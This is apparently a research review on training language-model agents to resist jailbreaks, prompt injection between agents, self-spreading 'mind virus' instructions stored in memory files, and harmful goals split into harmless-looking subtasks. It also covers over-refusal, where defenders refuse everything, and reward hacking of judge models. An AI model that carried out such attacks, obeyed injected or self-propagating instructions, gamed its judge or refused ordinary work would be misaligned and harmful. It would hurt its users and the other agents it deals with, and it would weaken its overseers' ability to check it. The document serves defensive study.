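1. The program draws a plain request from the WildJailbreak collection. Half of the requests are harmful, and half are harmless ones that resemble them.
2. For half of each kind, the model acts as the attacker. It reasons privately, then disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious. The remaining requests go to the defender unchanged.
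3. The same model, under different instructions, acts as the defender. It sees only the resulting message, reasons privately and answers.
4. A judge model, WildGuard-7B, labels whether the message was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal.
5. The program scores both roles, normalizes the scores separately for each role, and updates the shared weights.

The defender's reward has one part for harmlessness and one for correctly choosing whether to refuse. If each part is worth +1 or −1, the defender gets 2 for refusing a harmful message or answering a harmless one, 0 for refusing a harmless one, and −2 for answering a harmful one harmfully. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's reward, plus a bonus if the disguised request is as harmful or harmless as the original.

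Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Llama with its safety training removed. For the main baseline, they trained only the defender, on a fixed set of requests. They also tried adding supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers to 30,000 harmless prompts. The table shows the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with its win rate against GPT-4o on everyday instructions in the last column.

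| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | WildGuardTest attacks that worked | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed requests | 51.4% | 9.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 5.4% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed requests + fine-tuning | 50.5% | 12.2% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play + fine-tuning | 37.2% | 8.0% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

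Self-play clearly helps here, but the comparison probably overstates the value of an attacker that adapts. The fixed set seems to have contained only plain requests, so the baseline was never trained on disguised ones. Part of the gap could come from training on disguised requests, whether or not the attacker adapts. The advantage also shrinks on other models. With fine-tuning, self-play on Llama beat the fixed set by 4.5 points on WildJailbreak, the source of the training requests, but did slightly worse on the DAN and HarmBench jailbreaks.

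In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (2025), Jaques, a co-author of the method, cites a 95% drop in harmful outputs and a 5% rise in refusals. The 95% figure is close to the best case and matches Llama's result on plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest, where the rate of harmful outputs fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Llama's average improvement across nine safety measures was smaller, at 45%.

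All of these attacks imitate a human user, and most consist of a single message. X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, is the most relevant to a persistent sales agent. It succeeded against the three Qwen models 76% to 88% of the time before training and still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time afterward. Self-RedTeam is therefore good evidence about jailbreaks in chat but only weak evidence about negotiation between agents.

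### Attacks inside a team of agents

Evo-MARL trains a chain of three agents that analyze a problem, solve it and verify the answer. In each episode, the program picks one agent at random and inserts an attack prompt into the responses of that agent and every agent after it. The agents have to catch and correct the harmful content. They receive 1 point if the final response is safe and another 0.5 if it is correct, and they are penalized for unsafe or wrong responses.

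The attacker is a program rather than a trained model. It keeps a pool of attack prompts, alters and recombines them at random, and retains those that succeed most often. As the defenders improve, the prompts that no longer work drop out.

The JailBreakV and HarmBench columns below are for tests of whether harm spreads from one agent to another. In both, an image-and-text agent that is easy to jailbreak writes a harmful answer, and three other agents decide in turn whether to agree with it. MultiJail uses harmful questions of the kind a person might type, and MATH measures ordinary problem solving. All the models are from the Qwen2.5 family.

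| Agents | JailBreakV attacks that worked | HarmBench attacks that worked | MultiJail attacks that worked | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, untrained | 22.6% | 69% | 17% | 43% |
| 1.5 billion, trained | 17.4% | 48% | 13% | 48% |
| 3 billion, untrained | 51.7% | 76% | 43% | 57% |
| 3 billion, trained | 46.5% | 68% | 36% | 60% |
| 7 billion, untrained | 24.0% | 36% | 44% | 65% |

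Apart from the 21-point drop on HarmBench, the improvements are modest. The only baselines are untrained agents, so the experiment can't show whether the evolving pool works better than a fixed one. The test resembles a fellow subagent passing a harmful answer to the ordering subagent. It doesn't cover an orchestrator telling the ordering subagent to act.

Later in 2025, Pan, Zhang and colleagues, in *AdvEvo-MARL*, replaced the pool with attacker models that learn through reinforcement learning, and tested two attacks from inside the team. In one, a randomly chosen agent has a malicious personality. In the other, jailbreak text appears in messages between agents while they work on competition mathematics. The table shows results before and after training for teams of three 7-billion-parameter agents. In a complete network, every agent can message every other.

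| Network | Attack | Harmful final outputs | Agents that behaved unsafely at some point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Malicious agent | 21.8% → 1.0% | 40.4% → 19.1% |
| Tree | Malicious agent | 16.8% → 6.9% | 27.0% → 24.4% |
| Complete | Malicious agent | 33.7% → 0% | 43.1% → 2.6% |
| Chain | Altered messages | 13.3% → 0% | 15.0% → 1.1% |
| Tree | Altered messages | 31.7% → 1.7% | 22.5% → 3.9% |
| Complete | Altered messages | 33.3% → 3.3% | 67.8% → 45.2% |

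Of these experiments, this one most resembles the ordering subagent's situation, and its final outputs improved a great deal. The last row is still worrying, because 45.2% of agents behaved unsafely even though only 3.3% of final outputs were harmful. A team can correct such lapses before it finishes a joint answer, but often can't when it is placing orders, so developers should measure each agent's behavior as well as the team's output.

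The value of adaptation is less clear. Training with learning attackers gave a 12% lower attack success rate against a malicious agent than training with a fixed pool of prompts, but the difference was marginal for altered messages and hijacked user requests. An untrained 7-billion-parameter guard agent that inspected all messages did nearly as well on altered messages in the complete network, letting through 5.0% compared with 3.3%. The attack prompts also came from public jailbreak collections and read like jailbreaks written for a chatbot, even though they arrived through another agent. A real orchestrator that had read a doctored web page would probably send messages that looked much more like ordinary tasks.

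### Attacks on an agent with tools

The attacker in AgentSafeEvo writes whole tasks. Given a scenario, an intent and some tools, it writes the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies, and it can put the harmful element in any of these. It writes five tasks for each starting point, and the defender attempts each task eight times, calling tools over many turns. A judge model, Qwen3.8-27B, gives 1 point for staying safe and 1 for completing the legitimate part of the task, and deducts 1 for each failure, so the defender's reward is 2, 0 or −2. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average over the eight attempts.

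This creates a problem. An attacker can earn the maximum by writing a task on which all eight attempts score −2, but the defender learns nothing from that task, because GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks with mixed results. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on task i, and σ̄ is the average of these over the five tasks, the weight is

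$$w_i = 1 + 0.5\,\frac{\sigma_i - \bar\sigma}{\max_j |\sigma_j - \bar\sigma|}$$

Each task's weight ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, and both models' updates use it. A task that the defender passes four times out of eight gets a larger weight than one it always fails.

The attacker and defender both start from Qwen3-8B. The most informative baseline freezes the attacker after its initial fine-tuning. The frozen attacker still writes new tasks throughout training but doesn't learn from the defender's mistakes. The table also includes Prompt Guard 2, a filter for tool outputs. Lower scores are better in the first four columns.

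| Training or defense | Agent-SafetyBench | AgentHarm | AgentDojo attacks | MCP Security Bench | AgentDojo tasks done under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 50.4 | 22.2 | 60.4 | 53.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 44.1 | 54.7 | 16.4 | 59.0 | 47.4 |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0 | 30.0 | 6.7 | 38.6 | 61.4 |
| AgentSafeEvo | 17.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 31.3 | 66.5 |

On Agent-SafetyBench, the last two rows differ by 13 points. Updating the attacker accounts for about 8 of those points, and the weighting accounts for the other 5. On AgentDojo, which hides instructions in tool outputs, the frozen attacker did almost as well as the learning one. The largest gain was on AgentHarm, where the user makes the harmful request. On tests of general ability, accuracy stayed at about 66% on BFCL-V3 (function calling) and rose from 30.3% to 43.7% on ALFWorld (household planning).

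Wang and colleagues also paired attackers and defenders from different stages of training on 100 held-out starting points. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% against the final defender. So the defender improved a great deal, but training ended far from the equilibrium in the theorem. Training also made the attacker more effective against models outside the game, raising its success rate on GPT-5 from 12.3% to 22.5%.

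This setting resembles the ordering subagent's: it has tools, many turns and a request in the user turn, where an orchestrator's assignment usually appears. It doesn't include a sender that is a model with authority, or a sender that bargains. Wang and colleagues leave communication and delegation between agents to future work.

### Two agents that cooperate

WaltzRL trains two agents, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B. The training prompts are a fixed set of jailbreaks and of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, so the attacks don't adapt as the agents improve. The conversation agent drafts an answer, and the feedback agent labels it unsafe, over-cautious or satisfactory. If the draft needs work, the feedback agent writes advice and the conversation agent revises.

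The conversation agent earns 1 if its answer is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent earns the improvement that its advice produced:

$$R_{\text{improve}} = R_{\text{conv}}(\text{revised answer}) - R_{\text{conv}}(\text{draft})$$

The feedback agent earns 1 for advice that turns a needless refusal into a good answer and −1 for advice that ruins a good draft, but only if it labeled the draft correctly. It also gets a small reward for valid formatting. Training first freezes the conversation agent while the feedback agent learns to label drafts, then updates both agents.

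| System | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Original + Llama Guard 4, a safety filter | 16.0% | 48.7% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Conversation agent trained alone + filter | 7.3% | 20.7% |
| Both agents, untrained | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 9.9% |

The paper's abstract compares the first and last rows. Most of the improvement between them also appears when the conversation agent trains alone, so the feedback agent accounts for about 9 points of it on attacks and 2 on refusals. The filter also reduced successful attacks, but it raised refusals of harmless requests in both cases. The trained feedback agent intervened on only 6.7% of ordinary requests.

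The attacker here is a human user with a prepared prompt, not another agent. WaltzRL is more relevant to a system that can run a second agent to review the ordering subagent's plans. The reviewer would need to see planned actions as well as text, and it would make mistakes. WaltzRL's trained feedback agent labeled only 60.6% of drafts correctly on OR-Bench and 70.1% on WildJailbreak.

### Letting the attacker choose the sender

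A developer could adapt these games to source-invariant refusal by giving the attacker another choice. Besides writing the message, it would decide whether the message comes from the user, a tool, the orchestrator or a peer. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{(a,s)\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid a,s)}\big[r(a,s,y)\big]$$

where s is the sender. The attacker would concentrate on whichever sender the model refuses least, and training would then strengthen refusals there. The reward has to depend on the sender because the right response to a harmless message does. AgentSafeEvo already covers part of this, since its attacker can put the harmful element in the user's request or in a tool's description or reply. But none of the four methods lets the attacker choose between a user, an orchestrator and a peer agent, so extending the choice to other agents remains a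 proposal.

### How the training fails, and how to notice

An attacker can settle on one tactic. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic, and it produced "disinformation campaign" attacks even from unrelated starting requests. In self-play, no tactic exceeded 30%. Attack success rate doesn't measure variety, so the developer needs to track variety separately. Updating the defender helps because an overused tactic stops working, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Bullwinkel, Kim and Minnich (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that GRPO tended to reduce the attacker's variety over training, even though their method updates both sides. In the payoff table at the start of this section, refusing any mention of an approval becomes the defender's best habit again once attack A exceeds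 80% of the mix.

The attacker's rewritten requests may also lose the intent of the originals they were meant to disguise. Only about 60% kept it when the attacker faced the unchanging defender. The bonus for keeping the intent is meant to prevent this, and the developer can monitor that bonus as a separate score.

Defenders can also take the shortcut of refusing everything. When they do, the attack success rate falls, but so does the share of harmless requests they answer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared their method with LLM-LAT, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activity. On Llama, LLM-LAT reduced successful HarmBench jailbreaks from 25.9% to 2.3%, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 92.4%. It still answered 82.4% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak, so a developer who used only that test would have missed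 most of the damage. In a chain of agents, one needless refusal can stop every agent's work, and a later section reports measurements of this effect.

Two methods use the reward to discourage needless refusals. Self-RedTeam lets the attacker win by provoking a refusal of a harmless request, and AgentSafeEvo gives points for finishing the legitimate part of a task. Private reasoning also helped in Self-RedTeam. After self-play, Llama answered 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests without private reasoning and 85.2% with it. Adding ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93.6%. Shorter answers can be an early warning. In an AdvEvo-MARL run that scored each agent without comparing it to its group's average, the defenders' responses shrank by about 13% over the last 50 steps.

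Both sides can also learn to fool the judge. If the judge's scores keep improving while those from a different judge or a human reviewer do not, the reward is no longer measuring safety. Liu, Jiang and colleagues checked for this by training a model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and scoring the result with WildGuard. It did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the model trained with WildGuard. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* warns that judges which score one response at a time are hard to verify. Agents make the problem worse because the judge has to read text the attacker wrote, which could contain instructions for the judge. AgentSafeEvo instructs its judge to treat such text only as evidence. Where possible, CoER avoids the risk by using programs that check the record of actions or the final state of the system. Such a program could compare the declared purpose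 on each order with the laboratory's records.

Finally, as the attacks change, training may undo the defender's resistance to earlier ones, as happened in the example when the developer retrained on attack B alone. To detect this, the developer saves the attackers from earlier stages and tests each new defender against all of them.

Zhang and colleagues sometimes trained their defender against saved earlier attackers, and their attacker against saved earlier defenders. In one run of each variant, the agent safely completed 51.7% of tasks under adaptive attack when neither faced saved opponents, 52.2% when only the defender did, 52.7% when only the attacker did, and 54.1% when both did. These differences are small enough that they may be partly due to chance.

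The saved attackers were more useful for collecting demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues had them attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, kept the runs in which those models finished the task safely, and fine-tuned the defender on these runs. To separate the effects, they also collected demonstrations under fixed attacks and fine-tuned the original model on each set. The table shows how often adaptive attacks succeeded.

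| Model before fine-tuning | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| After adversarial reinforcement learning | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Adversarial reinforcement learning with no demonstrations left the rate at 25.8%. Imitating stronger models under fixed attacks therefore worked better than the attacker–defender game alone, and it is simpler to run. A developer with access to a stronger model should probably start with imitation and add the game afterward. When four saved attackers each got two attempts at every case, at least one attempt succeeded against the best defender in only 5.0% of cases. A new attacker trained against this defender, which stayed fixed, peaked at 0.59%.

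CoER's attackers all controlled tool outputs and started from the same base model as the defender. Zhang and colleagues note that attackers built on other models could expose weaknesses that these attackers miss, so the final tests need partners from outside the training game.

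## Training agents not to pass on self-propagating instructions

An attack on the ordering subagent can also reach the agents it works with. A self-propagating instruction is text that leads an agent to follow it and pass it on to other agents. For example, a sales agent might tell the ordering subagent to prefer its company on every order, save that rule in its notes, and give the rule to every agent it meets. If the subagent does all this, the company wins favor with agents it never contacted.

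### Two behaviors to train separately

Training has to cover both acting on self-propagating instructions and storing or forwarding them, because an agent can do either without the other. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which some agents adopted an instruction to run and pass on an install script, but inspected the script first instead of running it as told. In a few other cases, an agent carried out the requested action but refused to pass the request on. The first kind of agent may do no damage itself but still exposes others, while the second does the damage but doesn't spread the instruction further.

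A ban on all forwarding would make delegation impossible, because an orchestrator's job is to pass on instructions. The training labels therefore need to separate ordinary forwarding from the harmful kind. For the ordering subagent, they could look like this:

| Message | Act on it? | Store it? | Pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator: deliveries now go to another building, so update the orders and tell the research subagent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
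| Sales agent: these prices are valid until Friday | Treat it as an offer | As information | To the orchestrator, as a price report |
| Sales agent: always prefer us, save this rule, and have other agents save it | No | No | No, but tell the manager |
| The same rule inside a product document | Use only the product facts | Only the product facts | Only the product facts |

When the subagent reports the text to the manager, it should describe the text and say where it found it. Pasting in the whole text could expose other agents to the instructions when they later read the report.

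Evaluators should score the three columns separately. The test also needs a second session that starts with an empty conversation and the same files, because an agent that seems to ignore an instruction may have saved it for later.

### How the text spreads

The earliest demonstrations date from 2024. *Prompt Infection*, by Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari, showed that malicious instructions can pass directly from one language model to another, according to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026). Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had already shown such instructions spreading among email assistants. Those assistants automatically indexed incoming mail and retrieved it when writing replies, so the software did some of the copying. Training can change what the model does with a stored message, but it can't stop the software from storing the message word for word.

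Agents can also infect one another without exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates groups of people who exchange documents and each have a personal assistant with a private memory. One assistant reads a doctored document, remembers the instruction, and reproduces it in a later document that another person's assistant reads. In the larger simulations, the instruction reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight steps. The main experiments helped the attacker by including an outside service that restored the text whenever an infected assistant sent it a document. Without that service, the text degraded as assistants summarized it. Strict limits on outgoing connections would block this service, but assistants could still keep the instruction in memory.

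*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* notes that instruction hierarchy training doesn't directly address instructions that persist in files and return later. Some agents can edit a file that their software loads into the system prompt at the start of each session. If such an agent copies a sales agent's instructions into that file, text that had no authority when it arrived returns in the next session with the highest rank in the prompt. The model can then follow the hierarchy perfectly and still obey the sales agent, so training has to make it refuse to store the instructions.

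### Two simulated networks

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied text that spreads because agents are persuaded to copy it. They call it a "mind virus" and tested it in two settings.

The first was a team of six coding agents. One started with an idea in its system prompt and could only send messages, while the other five worked on a shared software project. The ideas ranged from concern for whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. Each agent ran for 30 turns and could then write in its memory file one last time. A judge model scored that file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if it scored 3, which required clear advocacy of the idea. For the whale idea, an agent that merely relayed a story scored 1. An agent could therefore pass an idea to the whole team and still count as uninfected, so the infection count is a poor measure of forwarding.

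In the second setting, a chain, two agents talked for ten turns each, and then the software erased their conversations but kept their files. Each newly infected agent then met agents with clean files, and this repeated for up to ten steps in the main experiments. The researchers also tested instructions to take actions in this setting, from creating a file with an advertisement to deleting a user's files. An agent counted as infected if its files contained the instruction and would probably lead it to spread the instruction in its next session. This is closer to what the ordering subagent's developer needs to measure.

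In both settings, an automated search had revised the texts over many rounds and kept those that spread best, so the results show what a determined attacker might achieve rather than how often such text arises on its own.

### What made agents more or less susceptible

Resistance varied a great deal between models, and also between tests of the same model.

| Model | AI supremacy idea, coding team | Instructions to act, chain |
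|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Immune | Immune |
| GPT-5.4 | Immune | About as susceptible as Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Immune | Susceptible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Susceptible | Susceptible |

GPT-5.4's results show why a developer shouldn't judge a model's resistance only by how it handles openly harmful ideas. Harmful content generally spread less well than benign content. In the coding team, an idea about the welfare of AI systems spread in all the models tested except DeepSeek V3.2, which failed to write it to memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute that failure mostly to a lack of ability, so it isn't evidence of resistance. But in the chain, the instruction to delete files spread between copies of Haiku because the text presented the deletion as helpful.

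Spread also depended on which agents could message each other. When the first coding agent could message only one teammate, who could then reach the others, few agents became infected. Texts that had spread well when all agents could message each other mostly failed at the second step. The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found no text that spread past the first agent through messages alone. Agents distrusted the posts, and an infected agent's own posts diluted the text. On the real Moltbook, the researchers searched about 700,000 posts and found roughly 2,000 attempts to start a chain, but no clear case of lasting spread from agent to agent. A few automated accounts had written most of the posts.

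A low infection rate can also come from distraction. Agents with a task spread the text less than idle ones, mainly because infected agents return to their work without passing on the instruction. That protection could disappear when an agent, such as the ordering subagent, has no work left.

The chain results show how much it matters where the sender stored the text. For each storage location, the table lists attempts to spread the instructions to act.

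| Where the sender kept the text | Partner infected | Sender failed to pass it on | Partner failed to take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed in the first agent by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| File loaded into the system prompt | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most of the difference between the last two rows comes from the sender. An agent that kept the text in an ordinary file often overlooked or dismissed it in the next session. Making the system prompt file read-only should therefore reduce spread without training, though the text could still survive in other files.

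### A short warning in the system prompt

The most effective defense in *Mind Viruses* was a paragraph added to the agent's system prompt. It explained that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to comply with any request to do something and pass it on. In the chain, this warning stopped the spread of instructions to act. Some warned agents also persuaded an infected partner to remove the self-spreading text from its files.

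The researchers then used their automated search to look for texts that would defeat the warning. None of the more than 150 texts tried over 15 rounds spread beyond one step. They ran this test only on Claude Haiku 4.5. The search can also miss texts that work. Earlier, with no warning in place, it failed to find a file-deletion text that spread on Haiku, but a different search method then found one. The result is strong evidence that the warning stops attacks of this kind, but a better attacker might get past it.

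The warning may work so well because every successful text openly asked the agent to pass it on, which is what the warning describes. Texts that asked less directly tended to die out, so an attacker who makes a text harder to recognize also makes it less likely to spread.

*AgentWorm* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It tested security instructions in agents' files on four other models and concluded that they were not reliable on their own. The two findings are compatible, because the malicious text in that study was already in a configuration file that the agent trusted, and the security instructions came from ordinary users' templates. A warning is probably most useful before the agent has stored anything, and it should be in a part of the prompt that the agent can't edit.

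The warning could also interfere with legitimate work. If the ordering subagent took it literally, it would refuse when the orchestrator asked it to change a delivery address and tell the research subagent. A developer should test the warning on such requests before adding it, and may need to limit it to instructions for each recipient to recruit more agents.

### Whether training can replace the warning

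Nobody seems to have published a study on training a model's weights to resist self-propagating instructions. Such training would be useful because the warning, like a safety policy in the system prompt, protects an agent only while it remains in the agent's context, and an infected agent can sometimes delete it.

The best indirect evidence comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted without being warned. When the researchers put the text in Sonnet's own system prompt file, it refused to follow the instructions, removed them and warned the other agent. A new search for text that would work on Sonnet also failed, even when the text asked for harmless actions. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the stronger Claude models have learned to see self-spreading ideas as harmful, and so behave as if the warning were always present.

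That is an interpretation, because the experiment compared finished models that differ in many ways. Sonnet may owe its resistance to general training against prompt injection, or to better knowledge of computer worms, which it mentioned in its refusals. GPT-5.4's susceptibility suggests that general capability isn't enough, but it doesn't show which of the other causes is responsible. The coding team is also some evidence against the interpretation, since the AI welfare idea spread in that group of models, which included Sonnet. A model that always behaved as if it had read the warning should have rejected that idea too, unless the warning works less well in teams.

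A controlled comparison would start with three copies of one susceptible open model, such as Qwen 3.5 32B. The first gets no further training, the second learns to refuse ordinary prompt injections, and the third learns, from the same amount of data as the second, not to store or forward self-propagating instructions. The developer then tests each copy with and without the warning, running a new search for attacks in each case.

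If the third copy resists as well without the warning as the first copy does with it, training can replace the warning for that model. If the second copy does equally well, the special data was unnecessary. All three copies also need to handle legitimate requests to pass something on, since a model that forwards nothing would look resistant. To test the explanation for Sonnet itself, Anthropic would have to train versions of it with and without the relevant data.

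One way to make the third copy's training data is to use the warning as a teacher. If w is the warning, x is a conversation containing a self-propagating instruction, and π₀ is the original model, the training would minimize

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid w,\,x)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The original model writes a response with the warning in its prompt, and the new model learns to give that response without the warning. Kutasov and colleagues used a similar step with their added system prompts. For legitimate requests, the developer should generate the response without the warning, or the new model will also learn the mistakes that the warning causes. The developer also needs to filter the responses, because a warned agent occasionally performs the harmful action before refusing to pass on the instructions.

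Like the other synthetic conversations, these texts should come from several model families. Many of the texts in *Mind Viruses* share a vocabulary of "resonance", "protocols" and machine consciousness, which Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute largely to the models that wrote them. When asked to write such texts from scratch, Kimi K2.5 included the "protocol" theme in 99% of them, compared with 27% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some texts without any of the themes still spread well, so a model that learned to reject only Kimi's vocabulary could miss them.

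Until somebody runs the comparison, the warning is the better-tested defense, and training should supplement it. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues studied another option, memory "vaccines", in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. A later section covers how these vaccines affect cooperation.

### Influence without a visible instruction

Both the warning and the proposed training depend on the model noticing a request to spread something. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a bias can spread when no message mentions it. They arranged six copies of Qwen2.5-7B in a chain and told the first to favor a three-digit number, chosen because it made the model more likely to name a particular animal as its favorite. Researchers don't fully understand why numbers have this effect. The agents then discussed the number, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that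 named the animal.

Agents further along the chain still named the animal more often, but the effect weakened with distance. With the chosen numbers, the first agent was on average about 20 times as likely to name the lion as in conversations about random numbers, and the sixth was about twice as likely. For the sixth agent, the difference was statistically significant for three of the ten animals.

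The effects on truthfulness were much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the researchers compared numbers chosen to raise accuracy on a test of common misconceptions with numbers chosen to lower it. The average accuracy gap was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 for the third. Accuracy was 78.7% with a neutral prompt and no conversation, and between about 71% and 74% after conversations about either kind of number, so having the conversation evidently mattered more than which number it was about.

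The spread was also partly visible, because the researchers explicitly told the first agent to share its love of the number. A model trained not to adopt and forward arbitrary preferences might break this chain even without recognizing the number's link to an animal. But Weckbecker and colleagues show that scanning messages for the final bias can miss it. A developer can check for the bias by comparing an agent's behavior after it talks with a suspect partner and after it talks with a clean one. Both models in the study, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, date from 2024, so newer models need their own tests.

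### How much resistance is enough

Training doesn't need to make every agent immune to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected agent meets k uninfected agents, passes the text to a share f of them, and a share a of those who receive it take it up. The average number of new infections per infected agent is

$$R = k \cdot a \cdot f$$

With 5 contacts, 30% adoption and 80% forwarding, R is 5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.2, so each round of infections tends to be larger than the last. If training cuts adoption to 10%, R falls to 0.4 and outbreaks die out.

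These numbers are invented, and the chain experiments measured worse ones. Agents with the text in their system prompt file passed it on in 77% of meetings, and their partners took it up in about 71% of those cases. That gives an infection rate of 55% per meeting, so R exceeds 1 once an agent has two contacts. When the text is in another file, R exceeds 1 once an agent has six contacts.

If a developer trains only a share t of the agents, and the rest keep 30% adoption, the average becomes

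$$R = 1.2\,(1-t) + 0.4\,t = 1.2 - 0.8\,t$$

R falls below 1 when t exceeds 0.25, so the developer must train more than a quarter of the agents. Training only slightly more than a quarter would still allow large outbreaks. When R is below 1, one infected agent leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infections, counting itself, and this average is large when R is close to 1.

| Share of agents trained | R | Average total infections from one agent |
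|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | No limit in this model |
| 25% | 1.0 | No limit in this model |
| 30% | 0.96 | 25 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 100% | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Training against forwarding helps in the same way. If trained agents still adopt the text 30% of the time but pass it on in only 20% of meetings instead of 80%, the required share falls to about 22%. But those agents may still act on the text, so damage can continue among agents already infected after the outbreak ends.

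One test in which the instructions fail to spread is weak evidence that R is below 1, because outbreaks can also die out by chance when R is above 1. At an R of 1.2, about 62% of outbreaks that start with one agent die out this way, if each contact succeeds or fails independently. A developer therefore needs to start many outbreaks, from different agents and with different texts.

The independence assumption is the most likely to fail, because copies of one model share weaknesses. If 10% adoption means that one text in ten works on every trained agent, R for that text is 5 × 1 × 0.8 = 4, even if the developer has trained all the agents.

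The calculation also assumes random mixing, in which every agent is equally likely to meet any other. Suppose a company has trained 90% of its agents, but the untrained 10% all work in one department and deal only with each other. Inside that department, R is still 1.2. The developer should train or isolate such groups first, along with orchestrators that have many contacts. A shared message board also violates this assumption because one post can reach every agent at once, as on the unsanctioned board that OpenAI's agents used in 2026 (discussed in a later section).

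Finally, the formula treats the rates as constant and every contact as new. Real agents meet the same partners repeatedly, which gives a stored instruction more chances to infect each partner but fewer new agents to infect. The text can also change as it spreads. When Papadopoulos and colleagues ran their chain for 20 steps, two of the four instructions to act produced altered versions that infected agents more readily than the originals. A developer who estimates R from the first few steps should measure it again later in the chain, using the versions that survived.

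## Training for harmful goals split into harmless-looking subtasks

The attacks in the last few sections all show the model a harmful instruction at some point. The poisoner from the first section avoids this by having each subagent buy one ingredient. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) formally defines such a split as a series of requests q₁ to q_k that together are enough to accomplish a harmful goal h, although no single request is enough on its own. Orchestrators also use task decomposition for every honest job, so splitting a task is not in itself a sign of bad intent.

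### What a subagent can't tell apart

Suppose the ordering subagent receives an instruction to buy half a liter of a common solvent. Let x be everything it can see, including its system prompt, the instruction and the results of anything it looks up, and let g be the overall goal. The goal can affect the subagent's behavior only through x. If x is the same under a harmless and a harmful goal, then

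$$\pi_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x,\ g = \text{harmless}) = \pi_\theta(\text{refuse} \mid x,\ g = \text{harmful})$$

Training changes θ, but the equation holds for every θ, so training cannot remove the limit. For example, a subagent that refuses the solvent to 5% of poisoners also refuses it to 5% of honest laboratories.

Refusals can still stop some poisonings. If the poisoner needs six ingredients and the subagent independently refuses each order 5% of the time, it will refuse at least one order in about 26% of attempts (1 − 0.95⁶). The subagent could also refuse to order one essential ingredient every time. This would stop every poisoning, but it would also block honest jobs that need that ingredient.

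Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, calculated the best trade a service can make when it can't tell which requests serve the same person. Let D be the number of honest requests it would block by refusing the least-requested part of every harmful task, and let B be the number it is willing to block. If attackers get one attempt, the lowest success rate it can hold them to is

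$$\max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right\}$$

The benchmark has 91 harmful programming tasks made of 365 parts. If there is one honest request for each part, stopping every task by blocking one of its parts also blocks 91 of the 365 honest requests, or about 25%. Stopping half the tasks blocks half as many honest requests.

The limit also affects how a developer labels training data. Suppose the developer labels the solvent order "refuse" in poisoning scenarios and "buy" in honest ones, but the subagent sees identical text in both. The fine-tuning loss is then lowest when the refusal probability equals the share of those examples labeled "refuse", so an even split teaches the subagent to refuse at random half the time. The developer should either label both examples "buy" or add text that distinguishes them.

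### Two cases of misuse that better refusals would not have fixed

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether people could get harmful results from models that refuse harmful requests. In one experiment, the goal was to produce working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, while neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone. Opus nearly always refused the harmful request when given it directly, but in the combined runs it received only harmless requests. The 43% would therefore have been the same even if Opus refused every harmful prompt.

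Refusals still mattered in that experiment. Opus never succeeded when it had to do both parts of the work itself. The combination worked because a weaker model was willing to do the openly harmful part. The poisoner's orders are harder to stop because none of them is openly harmful. The experiment's models are now old, and GPT-4 scored the results, so the exact rates matter less than the size of the gap.

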